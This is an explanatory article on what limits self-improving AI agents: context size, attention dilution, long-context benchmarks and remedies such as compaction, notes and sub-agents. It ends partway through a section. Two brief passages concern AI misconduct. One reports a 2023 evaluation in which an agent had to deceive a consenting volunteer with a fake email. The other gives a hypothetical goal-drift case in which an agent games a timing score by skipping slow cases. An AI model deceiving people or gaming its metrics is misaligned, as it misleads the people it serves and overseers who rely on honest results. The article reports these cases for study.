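# What limits self-improving AI agents: context, attention and goal drift compared with model capability

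## What is a self-improving agent, and what does it mean for one limit to bind?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and a program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then continues. A self-improving agent also makes lasting changes to how it works, such as keeping notes for later runs, writing new tools, or rewriting the program that runs it. Such agents do not improve indefinitely, and researchers disagree about what stops them first. The candidates are the limited amount of text the model can take in, poor use of that text, loss of the original goal over a long run, and the ability of the underlying model.

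### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces more of it, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 1,000 tokens of English make about 750 words. The output depends on the input text and on the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Nothing else carries over from one call to the next. For this reason, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the model a "stateless inference engine" in their survey of the field, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*.

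Anything that persists during a task therefore has to be kept by software outside the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, the current folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as list the files in a folder. The program executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until a reply contains no tool call.

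Suppose the request is to repair a failing test. On the first call, the model outputs a command to run the tests, and the program adds the resulting error message to the prompt. On the second call, the prompt contains the request, the first action and the error message, and the model outputs a command to open the file named in the error message. By the twentieth call, the prompt contains nineteen actions and their results, including every failed attempt, and this history is the agent's only memory of the run.

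The prompt also keeps growing, while the model's context window limits how many tokens it can take into account at once, counting both what it reads and what it writes. In a made-up example where the opening prompt takes 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the prompt reaches 200,000 tokens at the 96th call. Every call sends the whole history again, so the agent has sent about ten million tokens by then. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a step engineers call compaction.

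The program that does all this is the harness, often called a "scaffold". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness's work into six duties. It turns raw output from the outside world into something the model can read, selects what enters the context, decides whether the loop continues, executes actions, stores files and records, and checks the work. A harness can be very small; one used in an experiment described later has 142 lines of Python.

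### What an agent can change about itself

Ren and colleagues write an agent at time *t* as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the harness, broadly defined to include prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They define self-improvement as a change to θ or Σ that arises from the agent's own activity and outlasts the task. An agent that tries a repair, sees the test fail and tries something else has adapted, but this isn't self-improvement if the harness discards the history when the task ends. If the agent writes "start the database before running the tests" into a file that every later run loads, that change to Σ counts as self-improvement.

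Notes like that one are the easiest change to make. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a Claude agent that plays Pokémon, keeping tallies over thousands of game steps and drawing maps. After each context reset, it reads its own notes and resumes. A tool takes more work because it is code that the agent writes once and calls again, such as a more reliable way of editing files. Changes to the harness itself alter how the loop runs. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, found the same few inventions recurring across systems that rewrite harness code automatically, including a check that keeps the agent from finishing before it has run the tests and a counter that stops it from repeating the same failing command.

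They describe the usual procedure for such rewriting as a cycle. The system runs the current harness on development tasks and groups the failures by cause. A model writes a code patch for a recurring cause, and the system tests the patch on separate validation tasks. If nothing has got worse, the system adds the patch to the harness for the next round. The model writing the patches can be the one inside the agent or a different, stronger one. A few systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also let the agent edit the code that produces the edits.

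Changing the weights means training the model on data from the agent's runs. According to Ren and colleagues, this is slower and takes much more computation than changing the harness, and it affects everything the model does, while harness changes are quick and easy to undo.

They cover a large literature on weight updates. But in experiments where an agent's harness, tools or notes evolve, the model nearly always stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reviews many earlier systems that search over harness code or keep a memory of past edits, and singles out one that also trains the model. That system, *SIA* (2026), edits the harness until the gains level off and then updates the weights. Freezing the model is useful for the question here because only the software around it changes, so that software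 must be the cause when the score rises.

### The four limits

Context size limits an agent because the window holds only a certain number of tokens. Whatever does not fit must be dropped, shortened or moved to a file, and the model then works without it. Information can also go missing when an agent hands part of a job to a sub-agent that starts with an empty context. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which an agent had to deceive a consenting volunteer, a Harvard student, with a fake email. The agent delegated the background research but left the university out of its instructions. The sub-agent researched someone else of the same name, and the agent based its email on the result. The model could reason well enough for every step, but the sub-agent lacked a fact it needed.

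Use of context is a separate problem, in which the model fails to act on information that is in its window. Models of this type work by attention, which weighs the tokens in the context against one another to compute the next one. Anthropic's engineers note that *n* tokens form *n*² pairs, so a context of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs and one of 100,000 has ten billion. They also say that training texts are mostly short, so models get less practice at connecting distant tokens. The result, which they call context rot, is that recall of what is in the window gradually worsens as the window fills. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symptoms of this in long runs, where the agent retries an approach that its own history marks as a failure or loses track of which files it has read. This is a practitioner's list and gives no frequencies. If it is right, a larger window would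 not cure the problem, and Anthropic expects it to affect windows of every size for the foreseeable future.

An agent can also be limited by how well it keeps to its goal. In goal drift, the agent's actions move further and further from the goal it was given, even though each action may be competent. For example, an agent told to make a program faster without changing its output might start skipping the slow cases after several hours of watching a timing score. It reasons well about how to improve the score but no longer does what was asked. In a self-improving agent, the damage could outlast the run, because a note or harness rule written in pursuit of the wrong goal would carry over to the next run.

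The remaining limit is raw capability, meaning how well the frozen model does a single step when given a short, error-free context with all the information it needs and nothing else. To test for this limit, one can take the step where a run went wrong, give the model the relevant file and a clean statement of the problem, and see whether it still fails. A harness can partly make up for a weak step by splitting it into smaller ones or by running tests and retrying, but it cannot supply an idea that the model never produces. This limit overlaps with the second, because using a long context well is also an ability that a model learns in training.

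These distinctions grew out of early disappointments. AutoGPT, an open-source agent that Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, took a goal from the user, split it into sub-tasks and worked through them unaided. It was notorious for repeating what it had already tried. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) noted that it could not tell when it was stuck or had gone off task. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the finite context window. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues built that year from GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, and the simplest agent's harness deleted the earliest actions when the context overflowed.

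Any of the four explanations could account for a loop of this kind. The earlier attempt may have fallen out of the context window, or it may still be there but go unused. The agent may have lost the purpose of the sub-task, or the model may have nothing better to try. Some loops instead come from ordinary bugs in the harness, which aren't evidence about the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects that found 68 confirmed ways for an agent to run forever, in 47 of the projects. Nineteen of the 68 could exhaust the context window. In one example, a planner kept asking the model for a new plan with no cap on retries.

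### When a limit binds

All four limits are present in every agent, so the useful question is which one binds. A limit binds when relaxing it alone would raise performance more than relaxing any other limit alone.

An invented example shows how this works. A task has 50 steps, and the agent succeeds only if it gets through every one of them without a mistake. At each step it has a 1% chance of a reasoning error (raw capability), a 3% chance of a context error (something needed was missing from the window, or was there and went unused) and a 0.1% chance of a goal error. The errors are independent of each other and from step to step. The chance of success is then

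(0.99 × 0.97 × 0.999)^50 ≈ 12.5%.

Now halve one error rate at a time.

| Change | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Goal errors halved, to 0.05% | 12.9% |
| Reasoning errors halved, to 0.5% | 16% |
| Context errors halved, to 1.5% | 27% |

Context is the binding limit for this agent. A model that reasoned twice as reliably would raise the agent's success rate from 12.5% to 16%, while a harness that halved the context errors would more than double it. Neither gain would be easy to notice in a short test, because halving the context errors raises the success rate on a single step only from 95.9% to 97.4%.

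This answer holds only for this mix of errors. If the 1% and 3% rates were swapped, capability would bind by the same margin. The binding limit can also change as the agent improves. Halving the context errors twice, to 0.75%, raises success to about 40%, but reasoning errors are then the larger source of failure. From there, halving the reasoning errors gives 51%, while halving the context errors again gives 48%. An agent that repairs its own harness might well follow this sequence, with quick gains from better context handling and then a stretch where only a better model helps much.

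Real agents don't meet the assumptions, because they can notice a mistake and recover, and because one mistake may make the next more likely. Halving is also an arbitrary measure, because it treats a week's programming as equivalent to training a new model.

Shah and Kathrotia ran an experiment that comes close to the invented case. They took 60 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in Python projects, and held out 40 of them while the harness was being improved. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, solved 2 of the 40 with a bare 142-line harness that allowed twelve turns. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, solved 4 with the same harness. Improving the harness one component at a time raised the weaker model's score to 16. The stronger model solved 15 with the improved harness, so at that point switching models made no visible difference.

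In the bare harness, most runs used up their turns re-reading large files that had not been shortened. The first accepted edit, which compacted older results and added a running status line, raised the score on the 20 development and validation tasks fivefold. The harness was therefore the binding limit for this agent, and much of the problem was context. With only forty tasks, the difference between 2 and 4 could easily be chance, but the difference between 4 and 16 is unlikely to be. The weak starting point is a more serious reservation. A harness that never shortens anything is well below what commercial coding agents use, and a poor harness leaves more room for improvement. A different model also wrote the edits, so this was not self-improvement in the strict sense.

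Which limit binds matters mostly for how quickly agents can improve. If a harness limit binds, better software can quickly raise the performance of existing models, and an agent that writes software could produce some of that gain itself. If model capability binds, rewriting the harness yields little, and larger gains require better models. Which limit binds also affects how far one can trust a safety test. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results put no upper bound on the risk from GPT-4 or Claude, because somebody else could build a better harness around the same model. How much a better harness would improve on the tested performance depends on which limit was binding during the test.

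## How well does a model use a long context?

In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the first edit that helped shortened old results in the prompt. This frees room in the context window, but it may also help because models tend to use short inputs better than long ones. How much performance drops on a long input depends on the model, the task and the length, and the drop is much smaller for the strongest models now than it was in 2025.

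### How attention spreads over more tokens

Most language models are Transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from the rest of the context to the token the model is working on. Each head does this in three steps.

An attention head first computes a score for every token in the context. It turns the current token into a list of numbers called the query, and each token in the context into another list called the key. The score is the dot product of the query and the key, scaled by a constant, so it is high when the two lists match. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The weights are therefore all positive and add up to 1. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, for example, their weights are 67%, 24% and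 9%. Each token also has a value, a list of numbers that represents its content. The head multiplies each value by its token's weight and adds the results.

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so every irrelevant token takes a small share. Suppose that one token holds the fact the model needs, and that it scores 10 points higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens. Its weight is

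e^10 / (e^10 + n − 1).

| Tokens in the context | Weight on the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

The relevant token has the same lead in every row. At a million tokens, 98% of the weight nevertheless goes to irrelevant text.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dilution, called dispersion, must eventually happen. If all scores stay within a fixed range, the weight on any one token shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens grows. Transformers with a finite vocabulary meet this condition, so the result applies to every head in them that attends to the whole context.

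The proof doesn't establish that dilution is severe at the lengths people use. The lead a token needs to keep its weight grows by only 2.3 points each time the context becomes ten times longer. A lead of 17 points instead of 10 would restore the 96% weight at a million tokens, and training can teach a model to produce larger leads. The example also has only one head, whereas a real model has many heads in many layers, so an early layer can gather a sentence's content into one token that later layers find more easily.

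In practice, some irrelevant tokens get higher attention scores than others. If one misleading token scores as high as the relevant one, and both score far above the rest, each gets about half the attention weight, even in a context of 1,000 tokens. A few passages that resemble the relevant one can therefore do more harm than a lot of plainly irrelevant text.

Researchers have proposed several changes to the attention calculation. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames dispersion for the failures of models that search document collections at the million-token scale. One remedy it examines multiplies all scores by s × log N, where N is the number of tokens and s is a tuned constant. A relevant token with a lead of g then has a weight of about N^(sg) / (N^(sg) + N), which approaches 100% as N grows if sg is greater than 1. Another scores whole documents first and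 includes only a shortlist of them in the softmax.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with α-entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens that score far enough below the best. With α set to 1.5, a single relevant token that scores 2 points above the rest gets all the weight, however long the context is. The risk is that a relevant token scored too low gets no weight in that head, whereas softmax would have given it a small one.

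A simpler approach keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens. Some systems of this kind average the softmax weights of several heads before choosing the tokens. *DashAttention* (2026) points out that this makes the choice noisy, because the averaged weights are diluted too.

All of these remedies change the model. A self-improving agent with a frozen model cannot apply them, so it has to improve what goes into the prompt instead.

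### Finding a fact and reasoning with it

Dilution would make a fact harder to find. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether finding it is enough to solve a problem. They took short problems that models usually handle well and split each into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The problems were school maths, multiple-choice exam questions, short programming tasks and a toy task of adding three of 50 listed variables.

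In a separate run on the same problems, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. A model that recites the problem perfectly can find the information it needs. If it answers correctly without the filler but incorrectly with it, the error comes from how it uses that information. The score without filler approximates the model's raw capability, and the drop when filler is added shows how much the longer context reduces performance.

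The clearest result came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the exam questions. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, it recited 970 of 1,000 problems perfectly, the same number as without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model lost nearly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

In one such failure, a model had to find x3 given that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, the model restated every condition and worked out that x2 equals 100. It then answered that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

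Du and colleagues report an overall loss of 13.9% to 85%, meaning percentage points. Both extremes come from small open models with essays as filler. Mistral 7B lost 13.9 points on exam questions at 7,500 tokens, and Llama lost 85 points on the variable sums at 30,000 tokens. Llama's accuracy in reciting the variable lists had also fallen by then, from 100% to 83%, so failures to find the evidence may explain some of the 85-point loss.

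They then changed the filler to see what was lowering accuracy. The table shows the change in Llama's accuracy at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points.

| Filler | Variable sums | School maths | Exam questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | −85.0 | −12.3 | −24.2 | −47.6 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | −48.0 | −7.0 | −20.2 | −31.7 |
| Spaces first, then evidence and question together | −20.0 | −7.1 | −19.4 | −18.3 |
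| Masked tokens between evidence and question | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |

Accuracy fell on every task even when the filler was spaces, which contain nothing to confuse the model. Masking removes the filler from the attention calculation, so the softmax covers only the evidence and the question, as it does in the short prompt. Dilution therefore cannot explain the loss. The remaining difference is the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues connect this to earlier work on training, which suggests that models learn a positional bias.

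When the evidence is right next to the question, distance cannot be the cause, but the model still attends to 30,000 spaces. "Length alone" therefore covers at least two effects, extra tokens and greater distance, and no condition removed both.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Llama did worse on maths and programming with masked tokens than with spaces, which would be odd if masking only removed a source of difficulty. Masking may itself harm a model that wasn't trained on masked inputs. Du and colleagues also ran each experiment once. The prompt for solving the problem did not ask the model to recite the evidence, so a model that can recite it on request may not have attended to it properly while solving the problem.

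The three commercial models in the study mostly lost much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o dropped 7 points on maths, 3 on programming and 1 on exam questions, and still got every variable sum right. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on maths and lost 2 on programming and 4 on exam questions. The Claude figures are hard to use. Its scores for the variable sums and the programming tasks are identical, which suggests a copying error, and its exam score of 14.6% is so far below guessing that the model may have stopped answering in the required form. Du and colleagues didn't measure recitation in the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite, so the evidence for losses "despite perfect retrieval" comes from the two small models.

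If length itself lowers accuracy, a shorter prompt should recover some of it. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant text, then gave it a new prompt with only the copy and the question. Mistral's score on maths with 26,250 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on document questions from RULER, an established long-context test. The method depends on copying the right text, which is harder when the relevant passages are scattered or don't look relevant.

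The same distinction applies to an agent that has read a large file. It may be able to quote the function it needs and still ignore it when writing a repair. A harness that puts the function and the instruction together in a short prompt might help, but a better search tool would not. Fresh sessions and sub-agents also use shorter prompts, at the risk of leaving something out.

### Long-context scores in 2026

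The models Du and colleagues tested are now old. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 somewhat newer ones, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and reports that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks such as copying repeated words. Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it sells retrieval software, which is more useful if long prompts work badly.

For newer models, the most widely reported test is MRCR v2 with eight needles, which are very similar requests within a long conversation, such as requests for a poem on the same subject. The model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. The scores below are for inputs close to a million tokens, roughly in order of release. Most come from developers, some of them second-hand. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* repeats figures that Anthropic published in early 2026. Scores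 for later models come from CodingFleet, a vendor of coding tools, and AnotherWrapper's *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m* (2026), a table of published scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the company's own results.

| Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | AI Insight Log |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% | AI Insight Log |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | AI Insight Log |
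| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.1% | AnotherWrapper |

Small differences in this table mean little, because developers may group lengths differently and OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. OpenAI's models rose from 37% to 96% within the year, while Anthropic's score fell by more than half between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, so any points it still loses on this test come from longer contexts. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing".

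The context window has hardly grown over the same period. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million tokens in February 2024. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the same window size for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Recent progress has been in how well models use the window.

MRCR mainly measures whether a model can find a passage and copy it, and Llama could still do that while its answers got worse. GraphWalks requires more reasoning. The model gets a long list of links between points in a network and must follow them for a given number of steps or find every point that leads to a given one. Google claims that Gemini 4 Neon scores 95.2% on inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. This suggests that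 a model can reason in several steps over a very long input, at least when every line has the same simple form, but an agent's history is much messier.

Independent tests cover more kinds of work. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in May, before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon came out. It measured seven abilities, including retrieval, reasoning, memory and code, at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens, and added a set of tasks at fixed lengths. Each model received one overall score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million. On average, the second score was 24.3% lower. The drop was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 8.5%, and largest for GLM-4.7 without reasoning, at 60.5%. Scores fell most on retrieval and question answering, by more than 40% for several models, while code scores fell less in many models.

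Some of that loss comes from limited context size rather than attention. Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that was longer than a model's window. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, but *Long Context Benchmarks* gives the model's window as 256,000 tokens, so it received only part of the longest inputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 85 to 50 despite its million-token window, which is better evidence that a model can fail to use text it has received.

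Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, tended to lose less. Eleven of the 15 lost under 25%, while the non-reasoning models lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. This may be partly because a reasoning model can copy out the evidence before using it, much as in Du and colleagues' remedy. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and reasoning models also differ from the others in their training.

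Models still do worse with longer contexts at lengths an ordinary agent run reaches. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on document questions at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and finds a median loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents never mention. GLM 4.5 Air did so 12% of the time, up from 3%.

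The position of information in the input can also matter. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used information best at the beginning or end of the input and worst in between, an effect they called "lost in the middle". Du and colleagues put their evidence at the start of the prompt for this reason. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

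The kind of task seems to matter as much as the length of the context. *LEAPS* (2026) separates recall from state tracking, in which a model must follow a series of changes and give the final result. As the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall stayed fairly steady while state tracking declined smoothly. One missed change is enough to make the final answer wrong, so a small rate of missed changes causes more wrong answers as the series gets longer.

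*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) shows that a good long-context score can depend on the tasks being easy. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on the easier tasks at about 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed as the tasks got harder. The hard tasks may also exceed the models' raw capability, so long context isn't necessarily the cause.

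For the best models, then, the loss in retrieval has shrunk and moved to greater lengths. This is weak evidence about agents that write software, because Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between models' retrieval and code scores at the 128,000-token scope. An agent's history also resembles a state-tracking task more than a search for one passage. To know what a file contains after forty edits, a model that has only the history must apply all forty in order. A strong model with a history of 100,000 tokens is therefore more likely to be limited by keeping track of the current state than by finding a single fact.

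A harness can reduce this work by giving the model the current state directly. The running status line in Shah and Kathrotia's harness may have helped for this reason.

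## What is lost when an agent's history no longer fits?

A status line helps while the rest of the history is still in the window. In a long enough run, the harness has to leave out some of the history to make it fit. How much this hurts performance depends on what the harness leaves out and whether the agent can get it back.

### How a run overflows

A hypothetical agent is repairing a large program. Its opening prompt, which contains the instructions, tool list and request, takes 15,000 tokens. It then reads 40 files of 3,000 tokens each, bringing the total to 135,000. Each repair attempt adds another 6,000 tokens, with 2,000 from the model's reasoning and edit and 4,000 from test output. The table shows the attempt at which the history exceeds the context window.

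| | Window of 272,000 tokens | Window of 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full test output | 23rd attempt | 145th attempt |
| Test output cut to 1,000 tokens | 46th attempt | 289th attempt |

The smaller window is GPT-5's, according to *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025). At five minutes an attempt, with full test output, the repairs fill it in about two hours and the larger window in twelve. A larger window or shorter output delays the overflow, but a run that lasts for days will still overflow the window. Zhang and colleagues expect long tasks to involve tens or even hundreds of millions of tokens.

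The harness strongly influences when this happens. Shah and Kathrotia cite comparisons of one model in several commercial harnesses, where the most common failures, including overflow, depended on the harness's design, not the model family.

### What each remedy keeps

Suppose that during the fourth attempt, one line in the middle of the test output shows that an older program reads the same configuration file, so the file's format must not change. This constraint only becomes relevant at the sixtieth attempt, when the model considers changing the format.

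The simplest remedy is to cut long tool output as it arrives. If the harness keeps only the first 1,000 tokens, the line about the configuration file may never reach the model. Another kind of truncation drops the oldest messages. In July 2026, the official harness for ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games, did this once the history passed 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). This rule keeps the line in context for a while but removes it once it is old enough, however important it is.

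Compaction usually replaces the older history with a model-written summary, though some harnesses instead delete selected material, such as old tool results or earlier reasoning. A good summary keeps the main findings and the current plan. Zhang and colleagues object that compaction relies on some early details being safe to forget. When the window fills at the 23rd attempt, the line about the file format has not yet affected anything, so the summary may well omit it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the same objection to every irreversible choice about what to keep, because it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need.

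A long run also goes through compaction more than once. If each compaction shortens the invented agent's prompt to 30,000 tokens, that leaves room for 40 more attempts in the smaller window, and a run of 200 attempts needs five compactions. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each one has a 59% chance of surviving all five. That figure is probably too low, since a detail that made it into one summary is likely to look important when the model writes the next. Summaries also take up room. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a study of coding agents that produced redundant summaries as their conversations grew.

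Notes on disk survive compaction word for word, and the agent can write them as soon as it finds a fact, before the window is full. Shah and Kathrotia list persistent memory among the mechanisms that self-improving harnesses have developed on their own. Notes only help if the agent recognises that a fact is worth writing down and later rereads the file. They can also be too brief. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from one game, in which the model recorded its plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This preserves the order of the moves but not the reasons for them, which the model might need if a move failed.

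A harness can also end the session and start a new one from saved state. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) summarises an early Anthropic harness that did this. A first agent set up a list of features, a version-control repository and a progress file. Each later session made some progress on the program and left the code in working order. Because the code and the files held the state, a new session started with an almost empty context window, without the clutter from earlier attempts. Anything not recorded in them was lost, which could include the reasons for decisions.

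A sub-agent keeps bulky material, such as test output, out of the main history by reading it in its own context and returning a short report. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the general pattern as a stack of contexts, where the model reads only the active one and passes back only its answer. In the invented run, the report might mention two failing tests but leave out the configuration file, because the sub-agent's job was to find which tests failed. Information can also be lost on the way to the sub-agent, as in the test where an agent didn't tell its sub-agent which university a student attended.

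The remaining approach stores the full text outside the prompt and lets the model query it as data. Zhang and colleagues call their version a recursive language model. The harness puts the text in a variable in a Python session and shows the model only its length and opening. The model writes code that searches or splits the text, and the code can send each piece to a separate model call. Only a short extract of the code's printed output goes into the model's history.

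Anthropic applies the same idea to an agent's own past in its Managed Agents service. A log outside the context window records everything that happened in the session, and the agent can fetch any part of it. At the sixtieth attempt, the invented agent could look up the name of the configuration file and find the line from the fourth attempt. The log helps only if the agent searches it, but deciding to search is easier than predicting at the fourth attempt what will matter at the sixtieth.

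When a run fails after losing information, the transcript can show whether the harness was at fault. Shah and Kathrotia blame the harness if compaction dropped a constraint the model needed, and the model had either identified the right fix in its reasoning or solved the task on another try. They blame the model if the information stayed in the context and every retry still failed on the substance of the task.

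### Comparing the remedies on one model

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these remedies on the same model, Seed-OSS-36B. It uses 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require searching a large collection of documents, and 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

Their remedy, context folding, is a form of sub-agent. The model calls one tool to open a branch for a sub-task and another to close it. The harness then removes the branch's steps from the history and leaves only a message about the outcome. The folding agent and the summarising agent both had a window of about 32,000 tokens. The folding agent could open up to ten branches, and the summarising agent could summarise up to ten times. Two other agents kept their full history, one with the same window and one with a window ten times larger.

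The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, before and after further training with the same reinforcement learning method.

| Agent | Research, before | Research, after | Coding, before | Coding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, 32,000 tokens | 28.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| Full history, 327,000 tokens | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Summaries, 32,000 tokens | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
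| Folding, 32,000 tokens | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |

The scores before training are the relevant ones for an agent that improves itself around a frozen model. The small window lowered those scores by 19 points on research and 12 on coding. Summaries recovered about half of each loss. Folding recovered 70% of the loss on research and about half on coding, so neither remedy worked as well for this model as a larger window.

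After training, the summarising and folding agents scored close to the agent with the large window. The remaining differences were small. On the research questions, folding beat summarising by four points, which is six questions out of 150.

Folding scored highest, with 62.0% on research and 58.0% on coding, after a training method that Sun and colleagues designed for it. Before training, the model often did bulky work in the main history, or kept working in the same branch after finishing a sub-task. The method penalised both habits, as well as failed tool calls. The share of runs that finished within the limit rose from 81% to 94% on research and from 78% to 96% on coding, whereas ordinary training had lowered it to 74% and 61%. The other agents had no specially designed rewards, so the final scores are not a fair comparison of the remedies.

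The gains from training suggest that managing a small context window is partly a skill the model can learn. Better instructions may also help without further training. Zhang and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt greatly improved how GPT-5 divided up a long text, even when the examples came from an unrelated task.

They also compared remedies on inputs of very different lengths. The scores below are for GPT-5.

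| Method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a file, with the OpenCode agent | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive language model | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The research questions came with a thousand documents, far more than GPT-5's context window holds, so the text could not go in the prompt. Putting it in a file worked about as well as using the recursive model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also improved when the text was in a file, rising from 0% to 84% with Claude Opus 4.1. An ordinary coding agent that can search a file seems to be enough for this kind of task.

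Compaction scored more than 20 points lower on these questions. But to save money, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, to write the summaries, so a better summariser might have kept more of the important information.

The two OOLONG tests fit easily into the window, so overflow cannot explain the low scores. An OOLONG answer depends on nearly every line of the input, and an OOLONG-Pairs answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. Code can work through the input systematically by looping over the entries and calling a model on each. The recursive model's large lead on OOLONG-Pairs is therefore evidence about using context well or completing many small steps, not about fitting text into the window.

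The method is less reliable when the model writes poor code. When Zhang and colleagues also let the sub-calls make further sub-calls, GPT-5 mostly held steady or improved, but Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 48% to 26% on OOLONG while improving on the research questions. They attribute the drop to frequent syntax errors, which also affect the sub-calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of recursion helped on complex problems but lowered accuracy on simple searches. A second level also lowered accuracy, and in one case running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

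Zhang and colleagues used only fixed texts as inputs. An agent's history changes as it works, so a search may return an outdated version of the right line.

### What developers stopped needing

Developers have also reported which remedies they could remove when a better model came out. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) gives the most detailed account. It describes how an Anthropic engineer built harnesses that produce complete applications from a short request.

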